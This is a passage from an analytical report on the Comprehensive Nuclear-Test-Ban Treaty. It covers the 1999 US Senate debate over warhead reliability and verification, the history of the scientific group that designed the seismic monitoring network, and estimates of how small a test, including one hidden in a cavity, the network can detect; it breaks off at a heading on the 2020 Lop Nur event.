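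The former secretaries also warned that if testing stopped for 30 years, the country would depend on scientists who had never designed or tested a nuclear weapon. They cited the US Navy's torpedoes, which the Navy had not tested adequately before the Second World War. It took nearly two years of fighting to fix their faults.

Spring called the reliability of the deterrent the most important issue before the senators. He noted that the arsenal was shrinking from 30 types of warhead in 1985 to nine in 2000, so a fault in one type would affect a larger share of it. He concluded that the treaty would lead inevitably to American nuclear disarmament, because the military would withdraw weapons it no longer trusted and be unable to replace them. Kyl also objected on safety grounds. Only one of the nine types had all six available safety features, and he argued that adding the missing ones would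 require tests.

Daryl Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, replied that the military had already considered more tests to make some warheads safer. After the 1992 moratorium began, the Joint Chiefs reviewed a plan for 15 such tests, and the Defense Department, the Navy and the Air Force rejected the safety improvements as a poor use of money.

Opponents often cited a 1987 report from the Livermore laboratory. According to the report, a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases the problem was found only because testing continued. *The Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), the record of an earlier U.S. Senate hearing, reprints the report, which Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, had submitted.

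Kimball answered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories. Of some 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent. Both sets of figures can be right, because the 1987 report counts designs and the 1996 study counts individual defects. Inspectors may find dozens of minor faults in a design but miss the one that would stop it from working. But Dunlop and du Preez, in *The United States and the CTBT*, cite a National Academy of Sciences finding that all the failures discovered through testing occurred within three years of a weapon entering the stockpile. If so, the tests mostly caught mistakes in new designs and provide little evidence about the effects of age.

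The experts disagreed more sharply about what to do with ageing parts. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons since 1950, told the Foreign Relations Committee on 7 October that the laboratories could remanufacture warheads to their original specifications. He said the warheads would then be "as good as the day they were first made", and that the laboratories could repeat the process any number of times.

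John Nuckolls, a former director of Livermore, had told Kyl in September that remanufacture was risky. It might copy old defects and introduce new ones, because some specifications were inadequate, materials and methods had changed, and the people who made the original parts were leaving. Kyl added that environmental rules now banned some of the chemicals originally used. Garwin's case therefore depends on how closely the laboratories can copy the original parts and whether small differences matter. Kimball thought that deliberate design changes, which the laboratories could avoid, were the greater danger.

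Research that senators did not have in 1999 has since contradicted one of the opponents' more alarming figures. Kyl reported Schlesinger's testimony that some plutonium cores, known as pits, were about 30 years old and that one laboratory expected them to last only 35. Dunlop and du Preez cite a 2007 study in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, estimated that most pits have a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years.

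The two sides also disagreed about how reliable the arsenal had to be. Spring wrote that the Department of Energy had aimed for warheads that work 99 to 99.5 per cent of the time. Joseph Biden asked the Senate to suppose that 3,000 of America's 6,000 weapons failed. He did not believe any enemy would risk facing the 3,000 that still worked.

### What the laboratory directors said

Many senators sought guidance from the directors of the three weapons laboratories: John Browne of Los Alamos, Paul Robinson of Sandia and Tarter of Livermore. The directors had backed the treaty in early 1998, but they sounded more guarded when they testified before the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. Browne (1999), in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, warned senators not to take the safety and reliability of the warheads for granted. The directors also implied that,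 while stockpile stewardship was unfinished, nobody could guarantee its success.

Robinson went furthest, saying that testing the complete weapon was the preferred way to check it and that giving up such tests meant living with uncertainty. He also warned that if the United States kept to zero yield while others experimented up to the limit of detection, it would be at an "intolerable disadvantage". Better monitoring could have eased this second worry by lowering that limit, so that a cheat could hide only smaller tests.

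Senators drew opposite conclusions from the hearing. Inhofe told the Senate the next day that all three directors had said the United States must test its weapons to make sure they would work. Carl Levin of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that when he asked the directors whether they were signed on to the treaty, they answered yes, provided that the Senate wrote Clinton's safeguards into its resolution and stewardship received robust funding.

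The directors published a clarifying letter that same day. They wrote that there could never be a guarantee, but they were confident a fully supported stewardship programme would maintain the deterrent without nuclear tests. They noted that if it did not, the country could withdraw under the last of Clinton's safeguards.

The letter is consistent with the testimony, since a scientist can be confident of something without guaranteeing it. Many senators wanted more than confidence, and some set standards that no honest laboratory director could have met. According to the Congressional Research Service, John Warner wanted the case proved beyond "any reasonable doubt". Hutchison said that "close is not good enough", and Lugar wanted complete faith in whatever replaced testing.

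Kimball suspects that the laboratories stressed the difficulties partly to protect their budgets, which depended on unfinished projects. That may explain some of their caution, but Robinson told the committee that he had expressed the same view of testing many times before, so he had not invented it for the occasion.

The conflicting testimony affected at least one prominent supporter. Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had endorsed the treaty in January 1998, but during the debate he telephoned Warner to say that the Senate should postpone its decision because of the disagreement. He did not want the treaty killed, and hoped that modifications could make it useful.

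The promise to withdraw if necessary failed to reassure opponents. Spring argued that the United States almost never leaves an arms control treaty. His main example was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States had kept to despite a Soviet violation (it withdrew in 2002). Warner feared that the world would see withdrawal as a sign that America's deterrent was in doubt. Arlen Specter, one of the four Republicans who voted for the test ban treaty, replied that a return to testing would give that impression whether or not the country had ratified.

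### Lugar and the senators who put warheads first

Lugar's opposition is hard to attribute to hostility to arms control, because he had fought for Senate approval of the Intermediate Nuclear Forces treaty, the European forces treaty, both START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A commentary in the Congressional Record for 12 October said he had given the test ban the "kiss-of-death", because nobody could imagine a two-thirds majority without him.

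He judged the test ban against those earlier agreements and thought it was not "of the same caliber". He had separate doubts about stewardship, but he gave at least as much attention to verification and enforcement, and he worried that a treaty people saw as ineffectual would discredit arms control in general. Much of his criticism of verification concerned the treaty's rules, so the inspection procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have met more of his complaints than a denser network of seismic stations.

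Others were concerned first with the warheads. In testimony to the Armed Services Committee, the former weapons designer John Foster opposed ratification solely on the technical question of keeping weapons safe and reliable (*Statement of John S. Foster, Jr*, 1999). Kyl turned to verification only after discussing deterrence, ageing weapons, safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. Hutchison said she needed a "yes" on whether the United States could keep a reliable deterrent and on whether it could verify that others complied, but better monitoring could have given her only the second.

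### How much better detection could have answered

The opponents' objections differ in how far improved detection could have met them.

| Objection | What better detection could have done |
|---|---|
| Small or decoupled tests could go unnoticed | Answered much of it, by lowering the size of test a state could hide, but never to zero |
| Others would cheat while the United States obeyed | Answered part of it, by making cheating riskier and less useful |
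| An inspection needs 30 of 51 votes | Helped a little, by giving council members stronger evidence |
| A proven violation carries no sure penalty | Very little, since governments would still have to agree to act |
| The text does not define a nuclear explosion | Nothing |
| A country can build a crude bomb without testing | Nothing |
| Warheads may become unreliable without tests | Nothing |
| The United States could not add safety features that need testing | Nothing |

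Only the first two are mainly about detection, and even on those, better detection would have satisfied some opponents more than others. Opponents who feared hidden tests of many kilotons could have changed their minds if seismologists had shown that such tests would be caught, but this could not have persuaded Kyl as long as he counted a hydronuclear test as militarily significant.

Sykes believes that worries about verification and warhead reliability have long stood in for a larger disagreement about how to keep the country safe and prevent nuclear war. If that is right, an opponent who lost the argument about seismology would have relied on another objection. This explanation fits Lugar less well, because he had accepted other treaties once their verification satisfied him. But Lugar, Kyl, Hutchison and Inhofe all doubted that the United States could do without testing, so each would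 have had a reason to vote no even if monitoring had been perfect.

Specter shared some of the same doubts but voted yes. He thought neither verification nor stewardship was perfect, but that the risk was small compared with that of a nuclear arms race between India and Pakistan. He told the Senate that Warner, who voted no, had assured him the record was adequate for a vote either way, depending on how one looked at the evidence.

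## The view that verification science made the treaty possible but could not get it ratified

The dispute over senators' motives does not explain why they had a treaty to vote on. The third explanation for the treaty's fate is that research on monitoring was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient to get it ratified. Scientists spent almost two decades designing a monitoring system before governments began to negotiate the ban.

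Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna make the fullest case for the research, which they helped carry out. Their paper, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, is a history of a Norwegian seismology institute that the US Defense Department largely funded for its first 25 years. They write that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because scientists could not yet offer a satisfactory way to verify a ban on them. If so, weak verification had already prevented a comprehensive ban once.

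It cannot have been the only obstacle. The United States set off an explosion of nearly five megatons under an Alaskan island in 1971, and the Soviet Union set off one of four megatons under Novaya Zemlya in 1973. Seismometers could already detect explosions of that size, so the two governments could have banned them years earlier, but they evidently wanted to keep testing.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

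In July 1973 the disarmament conference in Geneva held one of its occasional meetings of seismologists. Console (2025), an Italian participant, recalls in *The GSE Story* that two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided afterwards that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate and a steady agenda. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

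Most of its members were seismologists. Experts from 21 member states of the conference, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan and Egypt, attended at least one of the first four sessions, and six other countries took part by invitation. The conference asked them to specify a network of stations, a way to send the data, and centres to process it, but not to negotiate a treaty.

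That separation from diplomacy helped the group survive. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing from a London research organisation, argues that because the group's research did not depend on progress in political talks, it kept the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little or no interest in one. The briefing also calls the group the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, which is an overstatement because the same conference was negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980.

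The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed linking more than 50 observatories around the world. Each would routinely send brief measurements of every signal it detected, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording, or waveform, only on request. Ringdal and colleagues regard this proposal as the basis of today's IMS. One important difference is that the main seismic stations of the IMS send full recordings continuously. The group in 1978 was planning for telex links that carried 80 bits a second.

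The scientists still needed political help to go further. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps, and Soviet experts had not attended a technical workshop outside Geneva for many years. In July 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador proposed using full recordings much more. Soviet experts also began to travel. Ringdal and colleagues say this change let the group redesign its system around newer technology.

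### What the three trials showed

The group tested its ideas in three worldwide exchanges of seismic data, mostly from natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Countries | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Basic measurements | 3 |
| April to June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Measurements and segments of recordings | 4 |
| From January 1995 | 60 by August 1996 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request | 1 |

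The 1984 trial showed that countries on both sides of the Cold War could exchange measurements. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The trial also exposed equipment problems and a lack of common standards.

In 1991 the group added a centre in Canberra and asked all four centres to agree on a daily list of seismic events, with mixed results. According to the group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), all four centres had reported only about 40 per cent of the events on the final lists. They failed to match more than half of the reported signals to any event. About half of the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many quarry blasts there while coverage of Africa and South America stayed thin. The experts concluded that a real monitoring system should have a single data centre.

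The same report says the group had "not yet" addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, although it called the subject crucial for governments checking compliance. Individual countries had studied the problem for decades. After 15 years of joint work, the group had developed a way to share evidence but had no agreed method for deciding whether that evidence showed a nuclear test.

The third trial was close to a working version of the treaty's seismic network. Its single centre in Arlington had a staff of about 50 and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. In *Monitoring a CTBT*, Ringdal (1996) reviewed the first year and reported that one centre could handle the expected volume of data. Where the network had enough stations, it detected and located events about as well as theory predicted.

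Ringdal also wrote that recruiting countries had taken much longer than expected and that coverage was still uneven. The group wanted to locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres on every continent, which he said would take considerable work. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to the same area, so a less precise location could leave inspectors searching in the wrong place.

### How the trials shaped the treaty

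The Conference on Disarmament agreed in August 1993 to negotiate a ban, and in December decided that the negotiators would take the group's work into account. Talks began in January 1994. Two months later, members of the group presented their plan for the third trial, and the diplomats realised they could save a lot of money by adopting its data centre for the treaty.

Late in 1994 the negotiators formed a separate team, under the British scientist Peter Marshall, to design the monitoring system. Many members of the GSE joined it. The team drew up the list of 50 primary seismic stations largely from those in the trial, and the GSE proposed the auxiliary network, which the negotiators changed slightly. By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones were already sending data, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques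 à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The auxiliary share was lower because the trial had relied on whatever stations were available, and too many of those were in North America, Europe and Australia.

The trial continued until early 2000, while the treaty organization in Vienna built its own centre. The United States then gave the organization the software. Probably few treaties have had so much of their verification system running before they opened for signature.

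Ringdal and colleagues say that before the talks, countries had shared little knowledge of radionuclide, infrasound or hydroacoustic monitoring, and nobody had tested those methods internationally on anything like the scale of the seismic trials. Negotiators still agreed on 80 radionuclide, 60 infrasound and 11 hydroacoustic stations within about two years, so not every part of the system needed twenty years of joint trials. But detecting underground tests was the hardest problem, and the seismic trial had already built a data centre that could take in the other kinds of data.

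The research had little influence on some of the most important questions. If detection had determined what the treaty banned, the ban would have started at the smallest explosion the network could reliably identify. Some delegations discussed a low threshold, but negotiators finally chose a zero-yield ban, which no network can fully monitor. Governments also decided early that they would judge violations themselves.

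The entry-into-force rule came from a different worry, that the test ban could take effect without the countries that mattered most. Many delegations had expected to require a set number of ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with 65. But by 1996 that convention was approaching 65 without either of the two countries with the largest chemical arsenals. To keep the same from happening to the test ban, delegations looked for a formula that would cover every nuclear power and every country close to becoming one, without naming them as such. They settled on the Annex 2 list of states with reactors.

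### Would politics have produced a treaty anyway?

Seventeen years passed between the creation of the group and the decision to negotiate, and political changes ended that wait, not better seismology. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United States and Britain stopped by 1992, and the Cold War ended. Ringdal and colleagues themselves credit these events with creating the conditions for negotiation, and describe the talks as "exploiting a window of political opportunity".

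In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, and as part of the same package they called for a test ban treaty no later than 1996. The Geneva talks were already 16 months old, so this decision did not start them. But the nuclear powers had long known that the extension was coming up, and countries without nuclear weapons had long demanded a test ban in return for not acquiring them.

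These events explain the timing of the negotiation well, but they explain less well how the conference finished a detailed verification regime in under three years. The same conference had taken 12 years to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the comparison is rough because most of those years fell during the Cold War and chemical plants pose different problems. The first two seismic trials and their evaluation took up most of the period from 1984 to 1992, so negotiators starting from nothing in 1994 could not have done that work before the deadline.

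Negotiators postponed some difficult matters, including how the data centre would screen out natural events. But the United States would probably have refused a simpler ban that left the whole monitoring system for later, because it had made reliable verification a condition of a test ban since the 1950s. The research therefore looks necessary for a treaty like this one by 1996. The evidence that it was necessary for any ban on underground testing is weaker, because a longer negotiation might have produced one.

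In his September 2026 remarks, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball attributed the treaty to decades of citizens' campaigns as well as to scientific research and negotiation. The seismologists wrote much less in their histories about the campaigners, who helped bring about the moratoria that made the talks possible.

### Why other countries ratified or held back

Britain and France ratified together on 6 April 1998, the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to do so. Neither still had a testing programme. France had finished its last series in the Pacific in January 1996, was closing the site, and had decided to maintain its warheads with the help of simulation. Britain had carried out its underground tests in Nevada, so the American moratorium had stopped British testing too. Both governments presented ratification as a step towards disarmament and against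 the spread of nuclear weapons. Confidence in the monitoring may have made the decision easier, but their other reasons were sufficient.

The Russian parliament approved the treaty in April 2000, a week after approving START II and days before a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened in New York. Vladimir Putin, who had just won the presidency, supported both agreements. Ratification also let Russia contrast itself with the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty six months earlier.

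Putin justified reversing that decision in 2023 by saying that the United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and that Russia could take the same position. The Russian parliament agreed, and he signed the law on 2 November. Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. It did not claim that the network had failed or that American tests had gone undetected.

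The other governments whose ratifications are missing have mostly given reasons of the same political kind in their public statements.

| State | Main reasons given | Concerns about verification |
|---|---|---|
| China | Says it supports the treaty and that ratification is still before its legislature; many outsiders think it is waiting for the United States | Wanted inspections to be harder to start |
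| Egypt | Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not prominent |
| India | The treaty sets no timetable for disarmament and lets nuclear powers improve their weapons without explosions | Feared misuse of other states' intelligence |
| Iran | The nuclear powers have not disarmed; the treaty places Israel in Iran's regional group | Feared misuse of other states' intelligence |
| Israel | The conduct of its neighbours and its own standing in the regional group | Wants the verification regime finished and protected against abuse |
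| North Korea | Says it needs nuclear weapons to deter the United States | Not prominent |
| Pakistan | Will not sign before India does | Not prominent |

India blocked agreement on the treaty in Geneva in 1996, objecting that it would preserve the advantage of countries that had already tested. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. More accurate detection could not meet India's objection, and might even have strengthened it by making the ban harder to evade.

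Israel is the clearest case outside the United States where verification matters to ratification. Better on-site inspection methods could address part of its concern, but not its worry that hostile neighbours might use inspections against it. Ringdal and colleagues note that the regional groups, which choose members of the Executive Council, brought the Middle East conflict directly into the treaty organization's work.

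When these governments have complained about verification, they have mostly worried that it would be too intrusive. The voting rule for inspections, which Richard Lugar thought too strict, was a compromise between China and the United States. China wanted a stricter rule and the United States a looser one, and more sensitive seismometers would not have resolved that disagreement.

Official reasons may conceal other motives, and a government that doesn't mention monitoring may never have cared about it or may already have been satisfied by the research. GSE membership offers some further evidence. Of the nine states whose ratifications are now missing, seven sent experts to the group at some point: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Working on the system together may have built trust among their scientists, but it did not bring their governments into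 the treaty permanently.

### What exists without entry into force

The treaty has had effects even though it is not in force. Its network monitors for nuclear tests and has also supplied data on natural disasters, including the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Norway's parliament decided in 1999 that the country should act as if the treaty were in force. NORSAR therefore advises the government on suspicious events, including details that the staff in Vienna have no mandate to provide.

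Declared nuclear tests have almost stopped. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organization, counts more than 2,000 test explosions in the 50 years before the treaty and fewer than 12 announced ones in the 30 years since (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. No country has announced a test since then.

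Floyd attributes the norm against testing to verification, but the timing makes it doubtful that verification started the halt. All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing by the end of July 1996, before the treaty opened for signature, and the treaty organization did not certify its first monitoring station until 2000. Monitoring may well have helped the halt last by reassuring each government that its rivals had not resumed large tests, but that effect is hard to separate from the political damage of breaking a near-universal taboo, or from the major powers' ability to maintain their warheads without testing.

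Sharing data also depends on political goodwill. In 1992 NORSAR and a Russian institute on the Kola Peninsula set up a small group of seismometers there, with a satellite link to Norway. The project showed that the two countries could regularly exchange data they had once considered sensitive. The link closed in September 2020, after Russian authorities banned sending full seismic recordings to foreign organisations.

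The most obvious gap is on-site inspection. In early 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. In October 2026 Kimball called the available seismic data inconclusive, in remarks published by the Arms Control Association. If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked the Executive Council for an inspection while any physical evidence was fresh.

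## How small a nuclear test can be detected

Scientists may know how to detect a nuclear test before the instruments are in place, and even a finished network can miss very small explosions. Seismologists had been working since the 1950s on telling explosions from earthquakes. By October 1999 the United States ran its own monitoring network, but the treaty organization had not certified any IMS stations. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities, according to the CTBTO (2026). It still could not say what had caused two small tremors in western China on 22 June 2020, the day the United States says China carried out a secret nuclear test.

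### From a tremor to a nuclear test

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the later of the two National Academies reviews, divides monitoring into stages. Analysts have to detect an event, locate it, and determine whether it was an explosion. Then they have to work out its yield, whether it was nuclear, and which country was responsible.

The ground is never completely still, so detecting a test means picking its signal out of noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method at the data centre in Vienna. Software compares the average ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and reports a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many IMS stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres, and combining their recordings suppresses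 the noise. In theory, an array of 16 instruments can detect signals a quarter as strong as the weakest a single instrument can detect, though the real gain is smaller. The software then looks for signals at different stations that could have come from one event, and analysts review the results, which include many earthquakes and mine blasts. One international bulletin lists more than 600 earthquakes a day, and mines use several million tons of chemical explosives a year.

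Seismologists give the size of an event as a magnitude. Events one magnitude smaller produce waves a tenth as large and are about ten times as common, so analysts using a more sensitive network have many more earthquakes to rule out.

Analysts locate an event by finding the place, depth and time that best fit the waves' arrival times at each station. Weak signals are hard to time, and waves travel at different speeds through different rock, so analysts can only narrow the location to an area. Depth also helps them identify the event, because one more than about 10 kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion.

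An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and sends out strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. A typical earthquake produces strong shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Shear waves travel at about 60 per cent of the speed of compressional waves, so the two arrive separately and analysts can compare them. For larger events, they can also compare compressional waves with surface waves, which are stronger from a shallow earthquake than from an explosion.

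The surface waves from a small event often disappear in the noise. Seismologists must then compare the compressional and shear waves in high-frequency recordings from stations within about 1,600 kilometres. The council gives examples in which seismologists used such recordings to identify explosions of only a few tons. The comparison is less reliable in regions such as the Middle East, where the rock weakens shear waves more than compressional ones and can make an earthquake look more like an explosion.

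To prove that an explosion was nuclear, investigators look for radioactive material, especially xenon. This gas does not react with rock, so some of it can seep up through cracks in the days and weeks after an underground test. The proportions of its radioactive forms help distinguish a bomb from a reactor. The treaty provides for xenon detectors at 40 of its 80 radionuclide stations, and the US Air Force flies aircraft that collect air samples. But the wind may carry the gas away from every station, and a well-sealed test may release very little, so finding no xenon does not prove there was no test.

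### The network in 1999, 2002, 2012 and 2026

By 1999 the methods for detecting large tests were well established. Until the 1990s seismologists relied mostly on waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres, which were enough to check the 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974. Identifying explosions smaller than a kiloton usually requires closer stations, and the National Research Council says the methods for using them were only beginning to move from research into real-time monitoring in the 1990s. Xenon detection was even less developed. In 1999 the treaty organization decided to run an international experiment on it, which began with only one prototype technology.

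The organization had certified three stations by October 2000, a year after the Senate vote. Certification is the last check before users trust a station's data, so an uncertified station may work well, and the third seismic trial was still collecting data from many of them. But senators had to judge the IMS by a trial and a plan for the network. They could also consider American national technical means, which the council rates as better than the IMS, but outsiders can't determine how good these were at the time of the vote because the information is secret.

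The 2002 review estimated that the completed IMS would detect and identify explosions of at least 1 kiloton with high confidence in all environments, provided that the tester did not try to hide them. The Arms Control Association summarised this as a "high probability" of detection by the IMS, national technical means and public scientific data combined.

The detection threshold was much lower in some places than this worldwide figure. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, quotes the review as putting it at around 100 tons in hard rock in many parts of the world, and at 10 tons or less at Novaya Zemlya. Proving that an explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear might take an on-site inspection, according to the 2002 review.

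By 2012 the council could draw on experience from operating the monitoring network. Its estimates cover only the primary seismic stations as they stood in late 2007, when 38 of the planned 50 were sending data. It counted an event as detected only if at least three stations would record it, because analysts need at least three to estimate a location. The yields below assume an explosion in hard rock with no attempt to conceal it.

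| Area | Magnitude detected with 90 per cent probability | Yield where rock carries waves well | Yield where rock carries waves poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |

Rock carries seismic waves well in North Korea, most of Russia and large areas of China, but poorly in Iran and much of Turkey. Explosions in the air or the sea are easier to detect. The council put the detection threshold for underwater tests at 10 tons or less worldwide, so Jon Kyl's worry about a device set off at sea was justified mainly because it might be hard to tell whose it was.

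The council found that the network's performance in 2007 was quite similar to what the 2002 review had calculated. This supports those who had trusted the system's design. It does not show that doubters in 1999 were unreasonable, because almost none of the network had passed its checks by then and the 2002 review had not been written.

The number of certified stations reached 264 in February 2011 and has grown slowly since. In February 2026 the CTBTO said the network could detect tests as small as about 500 tons, which appears worse than the figures from 2012.

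### Why 500 tons and a few tons can both be right

Part of the difference is between detecting and identifying. On 6 February 2026 the CTBTO said the network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) said instead that it could identify "events consistent with nuclear test explosions" from about that size. The second wording must be more accurate, because the CTBTO reported in the same statement that the network had detected two events "far below that level".

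The CTBTO's 500-ton figure is a guarantee for the whole world, so it also has to allow for the worst rock and the thinnest monitoring coverage. In the council's table, the worldwide threshold in rock that carries waves poorly is 560 tons, close to the CTBTO's figure. The CTBTO does not explain in its statements how it arrived at 500 tons.

The monitoring network may also perform worse in routine use than its calculated capability. Kitov examined more than 5,000 events that the data centre had listed since 2003 in and around western China, and estimated that the list was complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. That magnitude corresponds to a yield of roughly 350 tons under the council's formula for the region. The standard procedure leaves many weaker events off the list even though they leave traces in the data.

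Claims of much greater sensitivity usually apply to particular places. The council estimated that monitoring could detect explosions of about 200 tons from a distance, about 20 tons in countries of concern to the United States using stations within 1,600 kilometres, and about 5 tons when focused on test sites. These estimates are based on other open seismic stations as well as the IMS.

Comparing new data with recordings of earlier explosions can lower the threshold further. Waves from two events a few kilometres apart reach a station through almost the same rock, so their recordings look alike. A computer can slide the old recording along the new data and find a match even when the new signal is too weak for the standard detector. Kitov says this technique can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites a 2020 report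 by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Livermore laboratory, who thought the technique might let the IMS detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

The technique needs a suitable earlier event nearby. For stations within regional range, Kitov puts the allowable distance between the two events at several kilometres. A country could avoid the comparison by testing somewhere new, but it would have to dig and equip the site without anyone noticing. A match shows that the new event happened near the earlier one, but does not by itself prove that the new event was nuclear.

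Senators who asked in 1999 for a single detection limit were bound to hear conflicting answers, because the limit depends on where and when a test takes place. Kyl's warning about tests of a kiloton or less was reasonable for a test anywhere on earth. Lynn Sykes calculated that any explosion at Novaya Zemlya on 23 September 1999 must have been smaller than about a ton, but that figure applied only to one closely watched place on one day.

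### North Korea's six tests

North Korea's nuclear tests are the only ones since 1998 that can be used to check the International Monitoring System publicly. The CTBTO says the system detected all six declared tests, in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The National Research Council, writing after the first two, said that monitors had readily detected, located and identified both.

Public estimates of the yields of North Korea's six nuclear tests vary. The American Geophysical Union's release *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019) reports an estimate of about 250 kilotons for the last test, at the high end of the published range. It describes that test as about ten times larger than the previous five, which suggests that none of those greatly exceeded 25 kilotons. US intelligence put the first at less than a kiloton.

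The 2006 result is the most impressive, since the explosion was small and the network was far from complete. But North Korea announced its tests and carried them all out at one site, in a region of old rock that carries seismic waves well. Detecting all six declared tests does not show how often the network would detect a test that a country was trying to hide, because nobody knows how many undeclared tests there have been.

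### Hiding a test in a cavity

In a normal underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock and produces strong seismic waves. If the tester explodes the device in a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside. The rock flexes without breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker, by a ratio called the decoupling factor.

The often quoted factor of 70 comes from a single test. In 1966, in a test code-named Sterling, the United States exploded a device with a yield of 380 tons in a Mississippi salt dome, inside the cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion. An appendix to the National Research Council's 2012 review gives the measured factor as 72, plus or minus 8. A computer calculation just before the test had predicted about 125.

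In 1976 the Soviet Union carried out a larger test at Azgir, now in Kazakhstan. It exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across that a 64-kiloton explosion had created five years earlier. The cavity was too small to decouple that yield fully, so the decoupling factor was lower, at only 12 to 15. According to the appendix, stations as far away as Canada recorded the test. Kitov writes that decoupling hid an Azgir explosion from observers outside the Soviet Union, which is hard to reconcile with those recordings if both sources mean the same test.

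In 1999, Trent Lott claimed that decoupling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test. The appendix calls this "doubly false", because no one could fully decouple 70 kilotons and the IMS would confidently detect a signal the size of a 1-kiloton test. Kyl's more modest claim, that decoupling could make a 1,000-ton test look like a 14-ton one, was arithmetically correct for a fully decoupled test in salt. The appendix uses nearly the same figures, but says that the IMS could detect such a signal at Novaya Zemlya.

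Salt is the best material for decoupling because large cavities in it are easier to make and less likely to collapse. Hard rock gives a smaller effect. According to Liang, the 2012 review estimated it at a factor of 20 to 40, but nobody has confirmed this with a fully decoupled nuclear test in hard rock.

Multiplying the council's detection thresholds by these factors gives a rough idea of what a perfectly executed cavity test might hide.

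| Monitoring | No concealment | Decoupled in hard rock | Decoupled in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS primary stations, Asia, good rock | 90 tons | 1,800 to 3,600 tons | 6,300 tons |
| Stations within 1,600 kilometres | 20 tons | 400 to 800 tons | 1,400 tons |
| Monitoring focused on a test site | 5 tons | 100 to 200 tons | 350 tons |

The largest estimates for decoupled tests are well beyond anything a country is known to have achieved, since the best decoupled test was only 380 tons. Fully decoupling 5 kilotons in salt would take a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, some 900 metres underground. Digging it would produce spoil and traffic that satellites might see. The former Soviet Union left eight salt cavities big enough to decouple a kiloton or more, but all are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, not Russia.

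Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. For a 1-kiloton test, the factor by which it reduces the seismic signal falls from 70 to about 30 at 15 cycles per second and 10 at 25 cycles per second. Stations near the Chinese and Russian test sites often record frequencies up to 20 cycles per second. Xenon is more likely to escape from a cavity because the explosion does not heat the surrounding rock as an ordinary test would.

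The council's seismologists concluded that secret tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 were not credible for the countries that worried the United States. They acknowledged that experts had disagreed strongly about this for 50 years. Ford, who was a Senate staffer during the 1999 vote and later ran the State Department's arms control work, calls decoupling "a highly viable way to conceal a nuclear explosive test". But he is concerned with smaller tests of hundreds of tons, about the size of Sterling, so the two positions differ less than they seem to.

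A cheat would also have to predict how well the cavity would muffle the explosion. The failed forecast for Sterling suggests that this is hard, and even a small mistake could produce an unexpected signal.

### The Lop Nur event of 22 June 2020

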